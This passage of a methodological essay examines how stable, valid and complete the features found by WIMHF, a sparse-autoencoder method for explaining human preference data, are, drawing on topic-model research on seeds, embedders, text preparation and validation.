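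When Magsarjav and colleagues compared complete word distributions, the runs were more similar to each other than to the true topics for all five kinds of topic. When they compared only the top ten words, LDA recovered completely separate topics almost perfectly, but for overlapping topics the runs again agreed more with each other than with the truth. These conditions were favourable to LDA, because the data came from the process LDA assumes and the number of topics was correct. Neither condition holds for a preference dataset, and its concepts surely overlap, since a refusal often contains an apology and a suggestion to do something else.

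Real texts provide similar evidence. In *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models*, Korenčić, Ristov and colleagues (2021) measured how many of the useful topics found by earlier studies in political news and in texts about microbes were covered by various topic models. The best models covered 64% of the news topics and 44% of the biological ones. A model's stability was not correlated with its coverage.

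Low stability is still a bad sign. In Hoyle and colleagues' comparison, the most stable model also agreed best with human categories, and in GPT-2 most of the features' contribution came from the stable ones. But high stability shows only that a feature is not an accident of the starting values. A feature that amounts to "is long" would probably appear in every rerun too.

One could test whether WIMHF recovers a known difference by planting one. For example, a language model could rewrite one response in a tenth of the pairs so that it ends with a question about the user's budget. If the method works, most runs should produce a feature whose activations correlate strongly with the planted difference. Varying how many pairs contain the difference would show how common it must be before WIMHF reliably finds it.

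### Discovered features as hypotheses

Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs as tools for discovery is also a good reply to doubts about stability. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and no longer need the activations. If the feature was unreliable, for instance because it missed many texts that contain the concept, they can catch the problem at this stage. On this view, it hardly matters whether a second run would have suggested the same concept. A judge can label 10,000 response pairs for "expresses uncertainty", and researchers can then check whether those labels are linked to people's choices. Movva and colleagues did this for a dozen descriptions when they compared preferences across datasets.

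This defence works for claims that a concept exists in the data or predicts people's choices, but not for claims that a concept is absent, because nobody can label the data for a concept that never came up. Suppose a concept is equally common in two datasets and gets its own feature in 60% of runs on either. With one run per dataset, it will appear in one list but not the other $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of the time, and a reader comparing the lists would wrongly conclude that the datasets differ. A single missing feature is therefore very weak evidence of a difference. Movva and colleagues' contrast between PRISM and Community Alignment is safer because it rests on the general character of many features.

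Claims of completeness have the same weakness. Movva and colleagues say that a very small number of features is enough to summarise all the ways pairs of responses can differ. Labelling data can show that each listed concept is real, but not that the list is complete. More runs help with concepts that appear fairly often. A concept that gets a feature in 60% of runs will almost certainly appear at least once in ten runs, while one that gets a feature in 5% of runs will be missing from all ten about 60% of the time.

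Rankings can also change, because merging and splitting change effect sizes. Refusing the user's request has the strongest effect in LMArena, at −31 points, followed by cautious, noncommittal framing at −21 and Markdown formatting at +19. If another seed had merged refusals with an equally common trait that people don't care about, the mixed feature would have an effect of roughly −15 points and rank third. Labelling the pairs for refusals alone would recover the −31-point effect, but only someone who already suspected a mixture would think to do this.

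## Dependence on the embedding model, the text preparation and the number of features

A feature that reappears under 30 seeds could still vanish if the texts were cleaned differently, or with another embedder or number of features.

### Text preparation

Before fitting a model, topic modellers decide whether to keep punctuation, numbers and capital letters, delete stop words, and reduce words to their stems. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, showed that these choices have "profound effects" on results from real texts. They argue that a researcher's theory is usually too vague to settle the choices, and that advice from supervised learning doesn't necessarily apply. Their software, preText, shows how sensitive a finding is to the choices, and the University of Oxford's politics blog demonstrated it on campaign speeches by Donald Trump and Hillary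 Clinton. The five yes-or-no choices above alone produce $2^5 = 32$ versions of a collection, and a paper usually reports results for one of them.

Stemming counts "happy", "happily" and "happier" as the same word. It also merges "apples" with "apple", which loses the difference between the fruit and the computer company. Schofield and Mimno tested nine methods of this kind in *Comparing Apples to Apple* (2016), using scientific papers, news, film biographies and restaurant reviews. They ran LDA at least nine times for every combination of collection, method and number of topics. Stemming did not meaningfully improve likelihood or coherence, and it could make the topics less stable.

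Stemming raises a topic model's likelihood automatically because it leaves fewer distinct words to choose between (if every word were reduced to the same stem, each document would have probability 1). The stemming study corrected for this by comparing each model with a single word distribution over the same vocabulary. To test whether stemming changed the topics, it measured how much the grouping of words differed between stemmed and unstemmed runs, and compared that with the difference between two runs with the same preparation but different seeds. If the two differences are equal, stemming had no noticeable effect. A test of embedding models also needs to compare the difference between models with the difference between seeds.

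Correcting spelling can matter too. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026) studied 14,238 short survey answers in which American childcare workers described their biggest worries. They fitted a structural topic model, a relative of LDA that can take outside variables such as the date into account, before and after correcting 1,163 typing errors. None of the 30 topics kept more than two of its top five words. They did not compare runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much of this change came from the spelling corrections.

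### How BERTopic works

Topic models that start from embeddings depend less on such choices and more on the embedder. The best known is BERTopic, which Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, built from separate steps:

1. **Embed.** A pretrained model turns each document into a vector.
2. **Reduce.** A method called UMAP compresses the vectors to fewer numbers while trying to keep similar documents close together.
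3. **Cluster.** Another method, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions and makes each one a topic. Documents outside these regions are outliers and get no topic.
4. **Extract words.** BERTopic joins all the documents of a cluster into one and scores each word $t$ in cluster $c$ by

$$W_{t,c} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the word's count in the cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ its count in all clusters and $A$ the average number of words per cluster.

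Suppose $A$ is 1,000. If "sorry" occurs 30 times in a cluster and 40 times overall, it scores $30 \log 26 = 98$. If "the" occurs 60 times in the cluster and 600 times overall, it scores $60 \log 2.67 = 59$. So "sorry" ranks higher although it occurs half as often in the cluster.

The words only describe groups that the first three steps have already formed. Each document belongs to at most one group, so a polite refusal written as a list can be grouped as polite text, a refusal or a list, but not as more than one of these. *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (2026) found that BERTopic sometimes duplicates a theme, such as when it produced one Wikipedia topic with the words "game, season, team" and another with "game, league, play".

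In 2021, Bianchi and colleagues presented a neural topic model that uses both a document's embedding and its word counts. Grootendorst credits their work with showing that better language models may lead to better topic models. This also means that the topics may change whenever the language model does.

### Do the topics change with the embedder?

Most studies that compare embedders report only scores. Grootendorst ran BERTopic with four embedders. Topic coherence (NPMI) ranged from 0.149 to 0.173 on newsgroup posts and from 0.158 to 0.170 on BBC news. On Donald Trump's tweets, three embedders scored between 0.051 and 0.066, but an older one, Doc2Vec, scored −0.088.

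Koterwa and Świtała (2025), in *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations*, compared 18 configurations of a single embedding model. The model processes a text in layers, each of which produces a vector for every token, and a pooling step combines these into one vector for the text. The configurations paired six choices of layers with three ways of pooling. No configuration performed best on all three of their text collections, and removing stop words changed the best configuration in nearly every case.

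On United Nations speeches, the coherence scores ranged from −0.038 to 0.070, and the default configuration scored 0.035. The lowest-scoring configuration used only the vector of the marker at the start of each text, before any layer had combined it with the words that follow. That vector is the same for every text, so the clusters can't reflect what the speeches are about. With stop words left in, LDA scored −0.032 on the same speeches, only 0.006 above that configuration.

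Two quite different sets of topics can have the same coherence score. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes how the topics differed between the embedders it tried in BERTopic. One embedder had the highest coherence (0.26) but produced fewer topics, with overlapping clusters. Another put most documents into a few large topics, and a third produced 584 topics with a coherence of 0.09. Researchers still tend to choose embedders by score. For example, *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), which analyses chatbot conversations, chose its embedder mainly for its coherence and handling of noise.

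Jiang, Liu and Fisher look most closely at the topics themselves. They replaced BERTopic's default embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with text-embedding-3-small, which WIMHF uses. Average coherence fell from 0.09 to 0.07, and more answers became outliers. They also printed the top five words of the eight largest topics under each embedder, so readers can match the topics by hand.

| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | text-embedding-3-small | Shared words |
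|---|---|---|
| childcare, child, care, children, daycare | childcare, child, care, children, daycare | 5 |
| insurance, medical, health, healthcare, bills | health, medical, insurance, healthcare, care | 4 |
| financial, finances, stability, expenses, family | financial, finances, stability, stress, challenges | 3 |
| healthy, staying, health, everyone, healthcare | healthy, staying, safe, keeping, everyone | 3 |
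| food, gas, groceries, utilities, cost | cost, rising, prices, costs, food | 2 |
| covid, pandemic, getting, free, exposure | covid, vaccinated, vaccine, getting, virus | 2 |
| bills, debt, paying, credit, card | paying, bills, rent, pay, bill | 2 |
| housing, rent, house, repairs, home | husband, retirement, spouse, retire, job | 0 |

Only 21 of the 40 words stay the same when the embedder changes, compared with 37 of 40 when the embedder is kept and the typing errors are corrected. The broad worries mostly stay the same with the new embedder, but "rent" moves from a topic about housing to one about paying bills, and a topic about husbands and retirement enters the top eight. Someone who used these topics to count how many childcare workers worry about housing could get a different answer from each embedder.

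This evidence is weak because it comes from one seed and one number of topics, and the housing topic may simply have dropped to ninth place. Clusters can also change by chance when the embedder changes. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard pipelines often reach an agreement of only about 0.72 between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement. Separating the embedder's effect from chance, as Schofield and Mimno did for stemming, would require several seeds for each embedder.

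Some evidence also suggests that broad patterns hold across embedders. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) mapped the unprompted output of four families of language models with two large embedders. On both maps, GPT-OSS concentrated on science and technology, DeepSeek on religion, and Qwen often produced exam questions. But any good embedder should represent such large differences in subject, and the paper compared the maps by eye.

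Pooling topics from several embedders might help, but only with a sensible rule for merging them. *Mapping the maturation of TCM as an adjuvant to radiotherapy* (2026), a study of research on traditional Chinese medicine in cancer care, used two embedders and seven levels of compression. It merged topics whose ten-word lists overlapped by at least 98.5%. Two different lists can share at most nine of 11 distinct words, an overlap of $9/11 = 82\%$, so this rule merges only identical lists.

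### What the embedder settles in advance

An SAE learns features that reduce its reconstruction loss, so it favours differences that are both common and large in the embedding. If a difference occurs in a share $p$ of the pairs and moves the embedding by a distance $a$, a feature for it can reduce the average loss by at most about $pa^2$. Halving the distance therefore cuts this maximum reduction to a quarter. With only 32 features, the SAE leaves out small differences in favour of larger ones, even if people care a great deal about the small ones.

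Take a conversation in which someone asks whether to train for a marathon. Response A is encouraging and mentions that the race is 42 kilometres long. Response B is identical except that it says 24 kilometres. For embeddings of length 1,

$$\|e_A - e_B\|^2 = 2 - 2\,e_A\cdot e_B.$$

If the cosine similarity of the two responses is 0.995, their squared difference is 0.01. For a pair in which one response refuses and the other answers, the similarity might be 0.6 and the squared difference 0.8, so one refusal counts as much as 80 false figures. The BatchTopK rule will probably leave the marathon pair with no active features, and WIMHF would then exclude it when calculating any feature's effect on the win rate.

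A larger difference wouldn't necessarily help. The marathon pair points from "24" towards "42", but a pair about the number of hours in a day with the same two figures would point from "42" towards "24", because 24 is the correct answer. Unless the embedder also represents whether a statement is true, these differences have no common direction for the SAE to find. Sometimes the response alone also contains too little information, since "It's 42" can be right or wrong depending on the question, which WIMHF doesn't embed.

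Movva and colleagues left out objective questions partly because they doubted that embeddings encode correctness. They were probably right, but they didn't test it. (Their appendix describes the filter as removing pairs marked subjective, presumably by mistake.) Factual errors can still affect the remaining data, because ambiguous cases were kept and an answer to a subjective question can contain false facts. If annotators reject a response because of a factual error, WIMHF can't list that reason and may attribute the choice to another difference, such as tone.

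Long responses cause a related problem because many embedders ignore text past a certain length. The default limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is 256 word pieces, so two responses that differ only after that point have a difference vector of exactly zero. WIMHF avoids this by dropping conversations of more than 2,048 tokens (less than 1% of the data), well below its embedder's limit of about 8,000. But a single vector still has to represent the whole response. If an embedding behaves roughly like an average over sentences, changing one sentence in 20 moves it a twentieth as far as changing all of them, and $a^2$ falls by a factor of 400.

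Jiang and colleagues tested which SAE features for Llama 3.3 70B they could predict from an ordinary embedding of the same chatbot response. Some features were much harder to predict than equally common ones. The hard ones included web addresses, command-line options and an AI model's knowledge cutoff date, while the easy ones included musical artists and renewable energy. In a sample of 20 features from each end of the range, the descriptions of the hard features were about as accurate as those of the easy ones. So an SAE trained on text embeddings would probably miss some good concepts of this kind.

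Groups based on embeddings also tend to reflect subject more than style. When Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems by their embeddings, the groups were about time and distance, money, and counting objects. An embedder explicitly instructed to represent the style of reasoning gave much the same groups. Only the SAE, restricted to features about reasoning, separated solutions that proceed by "first" and "then" from those that explain with "so" and "since".

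WIMHF's subtraction helps here because two responses to the same prompt usually share a subject. But sampling may not be the only reason Community Alignment's features are mostly about content. An embedder that gives more weight to subject than to style would also make content features more likely.

### WIMHF's test with a second embedder

Movva and colleagues reran the whole pipeline on HH-RLHF with an open embedder based on ModernBERT. They matched features by their descriptions, as in the seed test, printed five pairs, and called them "qualitatively very similar". They take this result and the seed test to show that the features "are not artifacts of a specific embedding model or random seed".

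The embedder test therefore has the same weaknesses as the seed test, and one of its five pairs is also a poor match. In that pair, the original feature is about not giving instructions for a harmful or rude action, while its partner is "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information or concrete suggestions". A response can fit one description without fitting the other, as with a long, careful refusal or a short answer to a harmless question.

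In the paper's full list for HH-RLHF, withholding harmful advice raises the win rate by 14 points, while giving terse answers lowers it by 1 point. If switching embedders replaced a feature like the first with one like the second, a developer would miss the finding about safety.

Another original feature in the test, "explicitly references physical harm, punishment, or death", has no clear counterpart among the 24 accepted descriptions the paper lists for the same dataset and embedder. The feature may have failed the fidelity test, or the list may come from a different training run.

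A stricter test is easy because both embedders can process the same response pairs. Researchers can correlate the features' activations across runs, match the features one to one, and repeat this with ten seeds per embedder. That gives 90 comparisons between runs that share an embedder and 100 between runs that don't. If matched features correlate at 0.8 within an embedder and 0.78 between embedders, the choice of embedder hardly matters, but it matters a lot if the second figure is 0.5. The only substantial extra work is embedding the dataset a second time.

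Even close agreement would leave a doubt, because embedders aren't independent witnesses. They usually learn from large numbers of paired texts, such as questions and answers, and much of this material probably comes from the same public websites. Suppose that a feature's activations under two embedders are

$$z_1 = c + s + u_1, \qquad z_2 = c + s + u_2,$$

where $c$ is the concept in the description, $s$ is something else that both embedders pick up, such as length, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their separate errors. If these parts are independent and their variances are 0.2 for $c$, 0.6 for $s$ and 0.2 for each error, the two sets of activations correlate at 0.8. Each correlates with the concept at only $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$.

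Movva and colleagues note that their result fits earlier findings that different embedders learn similar features. If so, agreement between two embedders was likely from the start and is weak evidence that the features are right. Omissions shared by both embedders are even harder to notice. If neither embedder represents false figures, for example, both feature lists will omit them and therefore agree. A different kind of method, such as a topic model on word counts or an SAE on a language model's internal states, is more likely to reveal what both embedders miss.

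### A larger reader model

For methods that use a language model's internal states, the equivalent choice is the model that reads the texts. Jiang and colleagues compared SAEs for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. As far as they know, the two SAEs have the same architecture and number of features and were trained on the same kind of data. For 100 common features, they used the F1 score to measure how well a feature's activity agreed with a judge's labels. This score combines the share of flagged texts that fit the feature's description with the share of fitting texts that the feature flags.

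With new descriptions for each dataset, the larger model's median score was clearly higher on GPT-5's chatbot responses, which resemble the SAEs' training data. Model size made no significant difference on biology abstracts or mixed web texts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better SAEs would help more than bigger models. The comparison doesn't show whether the two SAEs contain the same concepts, since it only measures how well each SAE's features fit their own descriptions.

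Their tests on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, suggest that the number of features can matter more than the reader. They planted a few Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection. An SAE with 16,000 features couldn't detect the link between the language and the emojis, probably because none of its feature descriptions mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages. One with 65,000 features found some of the planted links, along with a lot of noise.

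### The number of features

Topic modellers never found a formula for the right number of topics. Held-out likelihood tends to favour too many topics. In Magsarjav and colleagues' experiments with known topics, NPMI generally favoured smaller numbers when the topics overlapped. Merging topics can raise coherence while removing a distinction the researcher needs, so Magsarjav and colleagues recommend also considering how much detail the analysis requires.

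Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features on all seven datasets. They counted the features that passed the fidelity test and were distinct from one another.

| | 32 features | 128 features |
|---|---|---|
| Share that pass and are distinct, average | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| Number this implies | 12.6 | 37.4 |
| Number in Community Alignment | 24 | 72 |

The AUC for predicting people's choices didn't improve with more features, which the paper takes as confirmation that the additional ones are largely redundant. But the number of distinct features tripled. The AUC can't show that the additional features are repeats, since some may be distinct but have no bearing on people's choices. The figures for Community Alignment are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a very small number of features can summarise all the ways in which responses differ.

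Part of the fall in the share may come from the test. With 128 features, the Bonferroni correction raises the lowest passing correlation from 0.18 to about 0.20. If each pair still had four active features, each feature would also be active on an average of only 3% of pairs, instead of 12.5%, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

The 39.3% (12.6 of 32 features) also conflicts with another figure in the same paper. In the comparison with principal components, 18.0 of the SAE's 32 features (56%) pass and are distinct, again averaged over all seven datasets. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two experiments may have used different training runs or different cut-offs for calling two features redundant. The discrepancy makes it unclear how many of the passing features are repeats at the default setting. In the comparison, 19.6 features passed, so 8% of them were repeats.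 If 19.6 also passed in the sweep, 36% of them were repeats.

Movva and colleagues call the choice of 32 features a judgement call and suggest using more for more varied datasets. The right number also depends on the purpose. For a short overview of a dataset, 32 may be enough. A developer looking for unsafe preferences would do better with 128, because missing a feature is worse for that purpose than reading the same one three times.

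## Whether a feature measures what its description says

Suppose WIMHF finds a feature that responds to short replies. In four out of five active pairs, the short reply is a question back to the user, so GPT-5 describes the feature as "asks for clarification instead of giving advice". In the rest, the short reply is a curt answer. People would still find the intruder among the feature's pairs, the description would have high fidelity, and the feature would reappear under every seed. But if clarifying questions lower the win rate by 5 points and curt answers lower it by 35, the feature's effect is $0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times (-35) = -11$ points. A developer who relied on the description would think that clarifying questions lower the win rate by 11 points, more than twice their actual effect.

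This feature is coherent and stable, but its validity is poor. Validity is how well a feature measures the concept named in its description, given what someone uses the feature for. The same feature would be good enough for a developer who only wants to find some clarifying questions to read.

### Validation in political science

Political scientists ran into this problem when they began to use topic models for measurement. Hoyle and colleagues describe an example study that tests whether donations affect what politicians talk about. The researcher names one topic "healthcare", calculates how much of each legislator's speech belongs to it, and tests whether money from a pharmaceutical company raises that share. But "medical research" might be an equally plausible name for the topic, and the finding would mean something quite different. A researcher can't tell from a coherence score which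 name is right, because "doctor", "medicine" and "patient" go together under either.

Grimmer and Stewart argued in *Text as Data* (2013) that researchers must validate automatic text analysis in each new application, because a method that works on one collection may not work on another. But when Ying, Montgomery and Stewart reviewed how researchers validate topics in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (2021), they found that extensive validation was increasingly rare, or at least not systematically reported. According to Hoyle and colleagues, the only validation in many applied papers is a list of each topic's top words.

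Ying and colleagues proposed checks that crowdworkers can do. They refined Chang and colleagues' intrusion tests to check the topics, and added tasks to check the labels that experts had given the topics. In the label tasks, workers compare the labels with individual documents. Hoyle and colleagues point out that the label tasks need a curated set of labels covering all the relevant topics, and that Ying and colleagues tried these tasks on only one dataset.

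WIMHF already produces 16 to 31 accepted descriptions per dataset, so a similar task would be easy to set up. A worker would read a pair of responses and four descriptions, one from the pair's most active feature and three from inactive features, and pick the one that best describes how the responses differ. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. A vague description would do badly even if its fidelity were high, because workers would also pick it for pairs on which its feature is zero.

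### Letting annotators name the category

A proposed name can influence the person checking whether it fits. ProxAnn, the method of Hoyle and colleagues, avoids this because annotators write their own label for a topic before they rate how well seven other documents fit it (the Fit task). They then rank the same documents from most to least representative (the Rank task). This follows the usual procedure in content analysis, where researchers derive categories from a sample of texts and then apply them to the rest.

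A language model used in place of an annotator ranks the documents by comparing two at a time. A statistical model turns the results of the 21 comparisons into a score for each document. Hoyle and colleagues repeated the whole sequence five times and averaged the answers.

They tested eight topics from each of three topic models on Wikipedia articles, and eight more from each on summaries of US bills. They matched the topics across models so that no model had easier subjects than the others, and recruited at least four crowdworkers per topic. The table shows how well the crowdworkers agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

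| Source of the topics | Wikipedia, Fit | Wikipedia, Rank | Bills, Fit | Bills, Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Neural model of Bianchi and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | 0.86 | – | – |

The bills have no control like the one in the last row, so the low agreement on them could reflect poor topics or the difficulty of legislation for people without legal training. Agreement also varied a lot between topics, and Hoyle and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models.

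The researchers ranked the models by comparing people's ratings with the score that each model gave each document. LDA did best, the neural model came second and BERTopic came last, with negative correlations for several of its topics. NPMI did not help predict which topics would do well, as its rank correlations with the human results were between −0.18 and 0.01.

Comparing annotators with each other and with the model separates two problems. If annotators disagree, the topic is often too broad or mixes several themes. One BERTopic topic, for example, received labels ranging from "Professional Basketball and Baseball Players" to "Sports champions". If annotators agree with each other but not with the model, the category is clear but the model measures it badly. BERTopic assigns each document to a single topic, so it can miss other topics the document fits. LDA sometimes assigns a document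 entirely to one topic because no other topic fits better. An SAE with only 32 features may make a similar mistake when a pair differs in a way that none of those features represents.

When Hoyle and colleagues compared answers for whole topics rather than single documents, GPT-4o mini had a 66% chance of matching or beating a randomly chosen annotator at rating fit on Wikipedia, and a 77% chance on the bills. Matching a typical annotator is easier when the annotators agree less with each other, so the higher figure for the bills doesn't mean that the model understood them better.

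To adapt ProxAnn to WIMHF, one could show annotators seven pairs of responses, always putting the response with more of the supposed concept on the left, and ask them to write down what sets it apart. They would then judge new pairs, including some on which the feature is inactive. For the feature in the invented dataset, some people would write "asks a question" and others "is short", and they would disagree about the curt answers, an ambiguity that GPT-5's single phrase does not show.

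### Explanations, expert ratings and flipped labels

Movva and colleagues did more validation than is usual in topic-model papers. Besides measuring fidelity, they compared the features with annotators' own explanations, had outside researchers rate the descriptions, and used one feature to change a reward model's training data. These checks support different claims, and each would miss certain errors.

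In Community Alignment, active features matched annotators' explanations 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. This is good evidence that active features often concern things that people noticed in the responses. A perfect match rate was unrealistic, because many explanations are brief and people often describe their own reasons poorly.

However, the judge was told to ignore direction. If a feature's description is "does not discuss AI" and the annotator liked the discussion of AI, that counts as a match. Reversing the sign of every activation would therefore leave the 60.4% unchanged, so the check can't show that annotators' stated reasons agree in direction with the effects WIMHF reports. Fidelity does test direction, but against a language model's labels rather than people's reasons. The judge could easily also record whether the annotator liked or disliked the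 trait.

For the expert ratings, Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features from each of five datasets, put each dataset's ten into one regression, and kept the 47 that remained significant. They call the rating exercise a basic "sniff test", which is fair because the raters judged only the phrases. The ratings show that the phrases are clear enough to check and that most would be worth a practitioner's attention.

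The label-flipping experiment tests the activations. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of LMArena's refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. In most of these pairs, users had preferred compliance with a toxic request. They then trained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for such models. Without the swaps, its accuracy on the safety questions was 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 swaps, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other questions, such as mathematics and following instructions.

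This is strong evidence that the selected pairs matter and that the feature is useful for finding them, but much weaker evidence that the description is accurate, because the reward model is never given the description. Swapping all 1,000 pairs could still improve safety a great deal if only 700 of them showed harmful compliance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about weaker activations. The LMArena data come from releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, and the feature is active on 16% of pairs. If half the comparisons remained after filtering, the feature would be active on about 19,000 pairs, and the 1,000 flipped pairs would be the strongest 5%. GPT-5 writes its description from pairs in much the same range. Flipping 1,000 pairs found by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that" would show how much the SAE improves on a simple method.

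How much impurity is acceptable depends on the use. Movva and colleagues also applied the 1,000 flips to LMArena's ranking of chatbots, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. If some of the flipped pairs contained refusals of harmless requests, chatbots would gain points for being unhelpful. A few hundred such pairs might not spoil a reward model, but they could change a chatbot's place in a ranking.

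### The sustainability feature

Movva and colleagues attribute the −34 points for emphasising sustainability in Community Alignment to its irrelevance to the requests, not to hostility towards the subject. The description may be perfectly accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude that people dislike a trait just because responses with it lose.

Leaving out the prompt makes this mistake easy. In the following invented case, people like to read about sustainability when it is relevant.

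| Is sustainability relevant to the request? | Share of pairs | Win rate of the response that emphasises it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 60% | +20 points |
| No | 90% | 30% | −40 points |
| All pairs | 100% | 33% | −34 points |

WIMHF would report only the last row, because neither its SAE nor its regression includes the prompt. Let $q$ be 1 if sustainability is relevant to the request and 0 if not. One could then fit

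$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \delta z q + \gamma x),$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation and $x$ the difference in length, as before. In the invented case, $\beta$ would be negative and $\delta$ positive. Movva and colleagues found that prompts added little to the prediction of people's choices on average, but this doesn't rule out such a reversal. It would affect a tenth of the pairs for one feature, which would barely change the overall accuracy.

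Correlated features can mislead in a similar way, because each has its own regression. A response that turns to sustainability may also give less practical advice, for example. If $b_s$ is the effect of sustainability itself, $b_d$ the effect of answering directly, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two activations, the separate regression for sustainability gives a coefficient of about

$$b_s + \rho\, b_d.$$

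This is exact for a linear regression on standardised variables and approximate for WIMHF's logistic regression. With $b_s = 0$, $b_d = 0.4$ and $\rho = -0.5$, the coefficient is −0.2, so sustainability looks unpopular even though nobody minds it.

Directness alone is unlikely to explain the reported effect of sustainability. The reported coefficients are −0.28 for sustainability and 0.39 for giving direct, practical answers, so directness could account for the whole effect only if the correlation between the two features were $\rho = -0.28/0.39 = -0.72$. But the features are active on 13% and 24% of pairs. Even if every pair that activates the sustainability feature also activated the directness feature in the opposite direction, and all activations were equally strong, the correlation would be only $-\sqrt{13/24} = -0.74$. Sustainability is also very probably one of the ten Community Alignment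 features that all stayed significant when included in one regression. Responses that emphasise sustainability therefore do seem to lose for some reason that the other features don't capture.

Irrelevance to the prompt is a good explanation for why annotators tend to disfavour responses that emphasise sustainability, but probably not a complete one. The size of the effect differs significantly with annotators' politics and country, which suggests that their values matter too. The coefficient also varies between individual annotators, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.22 around the mean of −0.28. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, as in the fitted model, about one annotator in ten prefers responses that emphasise sustainability.

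One of the three printed examples doesn't fit the explanation well either. Someone asks what is driving the growth of remote work. The winning response names well-being and work-life balance, while the losing one names environmental concerns. The losing response does answer the question, although people may have found it less convincing.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could make two copies of each of several ordinary responses, add a sentence about sustainability to one and an equally long sentence on another topic to the other, and have people choose between them. If they did this for prompts where sustainability is relevant and prompts where it isn't, they could measure the effect directly in each case.

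The HH-RLHF feature "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer" can be misread in a similar way. Movva and colleagues worry that a reward model will learn to avoid all uncertainty, when the annotators may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. The description also covers both honest admissions that nobody knows the answer and dishonest dodging of questions that have one. If annotators object only to dodging, a developer who trusts the 14-point penalty could end up with an overconfident chatbot. To find out, one would need some responses that only express uncertainty and others that only deflect.

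### Missing concepts

All 32 features could be valid and still leave out what matters most. Topic modellers check for such omissions by measuring coverage, the share of reference topics that a model finds. Korenčić and colleagues used 133 reference topics for political news and 112 for microbes. A learned topic matched a reference topic only if a person interpreting both as specifically as possible would see the same concept. A classifier trained on 300 hand-labelled pairs judged these matches almost as consistently as the human annotators did.

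LDA with 50 topics covered only 14% of the news topics and 1% of the biological ones, compared with 64% and 44% for the best models. With 200 topics, LDA covered 47% and 16%. With 50 topics, it found 40% of the largest quarter of the news topics and none of the smallest quarter, which included the war in Yemen. Abstract topics were also harder to find. The best model on the news texts covered 80% of the concrete topics, such as people and events, but 47% of the abstract ones.

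These figures may be too generous. People compiled the reference topics by inspecting and cleaning up the output of earlier topic models, so the list excludes concepts that none of those models had found. Coherence scores poorly predicted whether a topic matched anything on the list, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.35.

WIMHF has few features, and many of them concern abstract matters such as tone, so its coverage is worth testing too. Community Alignment already contains useful data for this. Of the 5,000 explanations that Movva and colleagues checked, about 1,980 matched none of the pair's active features. Some of these are surely too vague to match anything, but others may give reasons that WIMHF has no feature for. Someone could group them by reason and count how many of the common reasons are missing from WIMHF's features.

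Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested coverage more directly, and an SAE did badly. They compared it with HARP, a language-model agent that searches a database instead of using learned features. The database holds 26 million internal states of the language model Gemma 2 9B, each with the text around it. For a new document, HARP averages the model's internal states and works as follows:

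1. It retrieves the stored states most similar to the average.
2. It reads the texts around them and guesses what concept they share.
3. It constructs a direction for that concept and removes it from the average.
4. It searches again with what is left, until it has five concepts.

A judge compared the five concepts for each of 200 bill summaries and 200 Wikipedia passages with the text and with concepts that people wrote. HARP's coverage was up to 1.9 times the SAE's. Its concepts were also more specific than the SAE's, which often had generic descriptions.

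We can infer little about WIMHF from this result, because the comparison used a ready-made SAE. Its developers had trained it on a large general collection of Gemma's internal states, not on embeddings of bills or Wikipedia passages. HARP's database also contained too little legal text at first, and it did well on the bills only after Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents. They see being able to add documents as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE would need retraining. That takes a lot of compute for an SAE of that size, but little for one with 32 features.

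The SAE may also have lost partly because its descriptions were poor. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) reports that ready-made feature descriptions are usually poor on data unlike the SAE's training data. Carlson therefore has a language model write new descriptions from some texts in the dataset being studied, and tests them on other texts from the same dataset. A fairer comparison would write and test the SAE's descriptions this way, and would also include a small SAE trained on each collection.

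Researchers can plant known traits in texts to distinguish concepts that a method missed from those it found but misnamed. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, generated 200 cover letters with 16 known traits, such as years of experience and involvement in open-source software. They counted a trait as tracked if a discovered feature's scores correlated with it, and checked separately whether that feature's name matched the trait.

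| Method | Traits tracked, of 16 | Tracked under a matching name |
|---|---|---|
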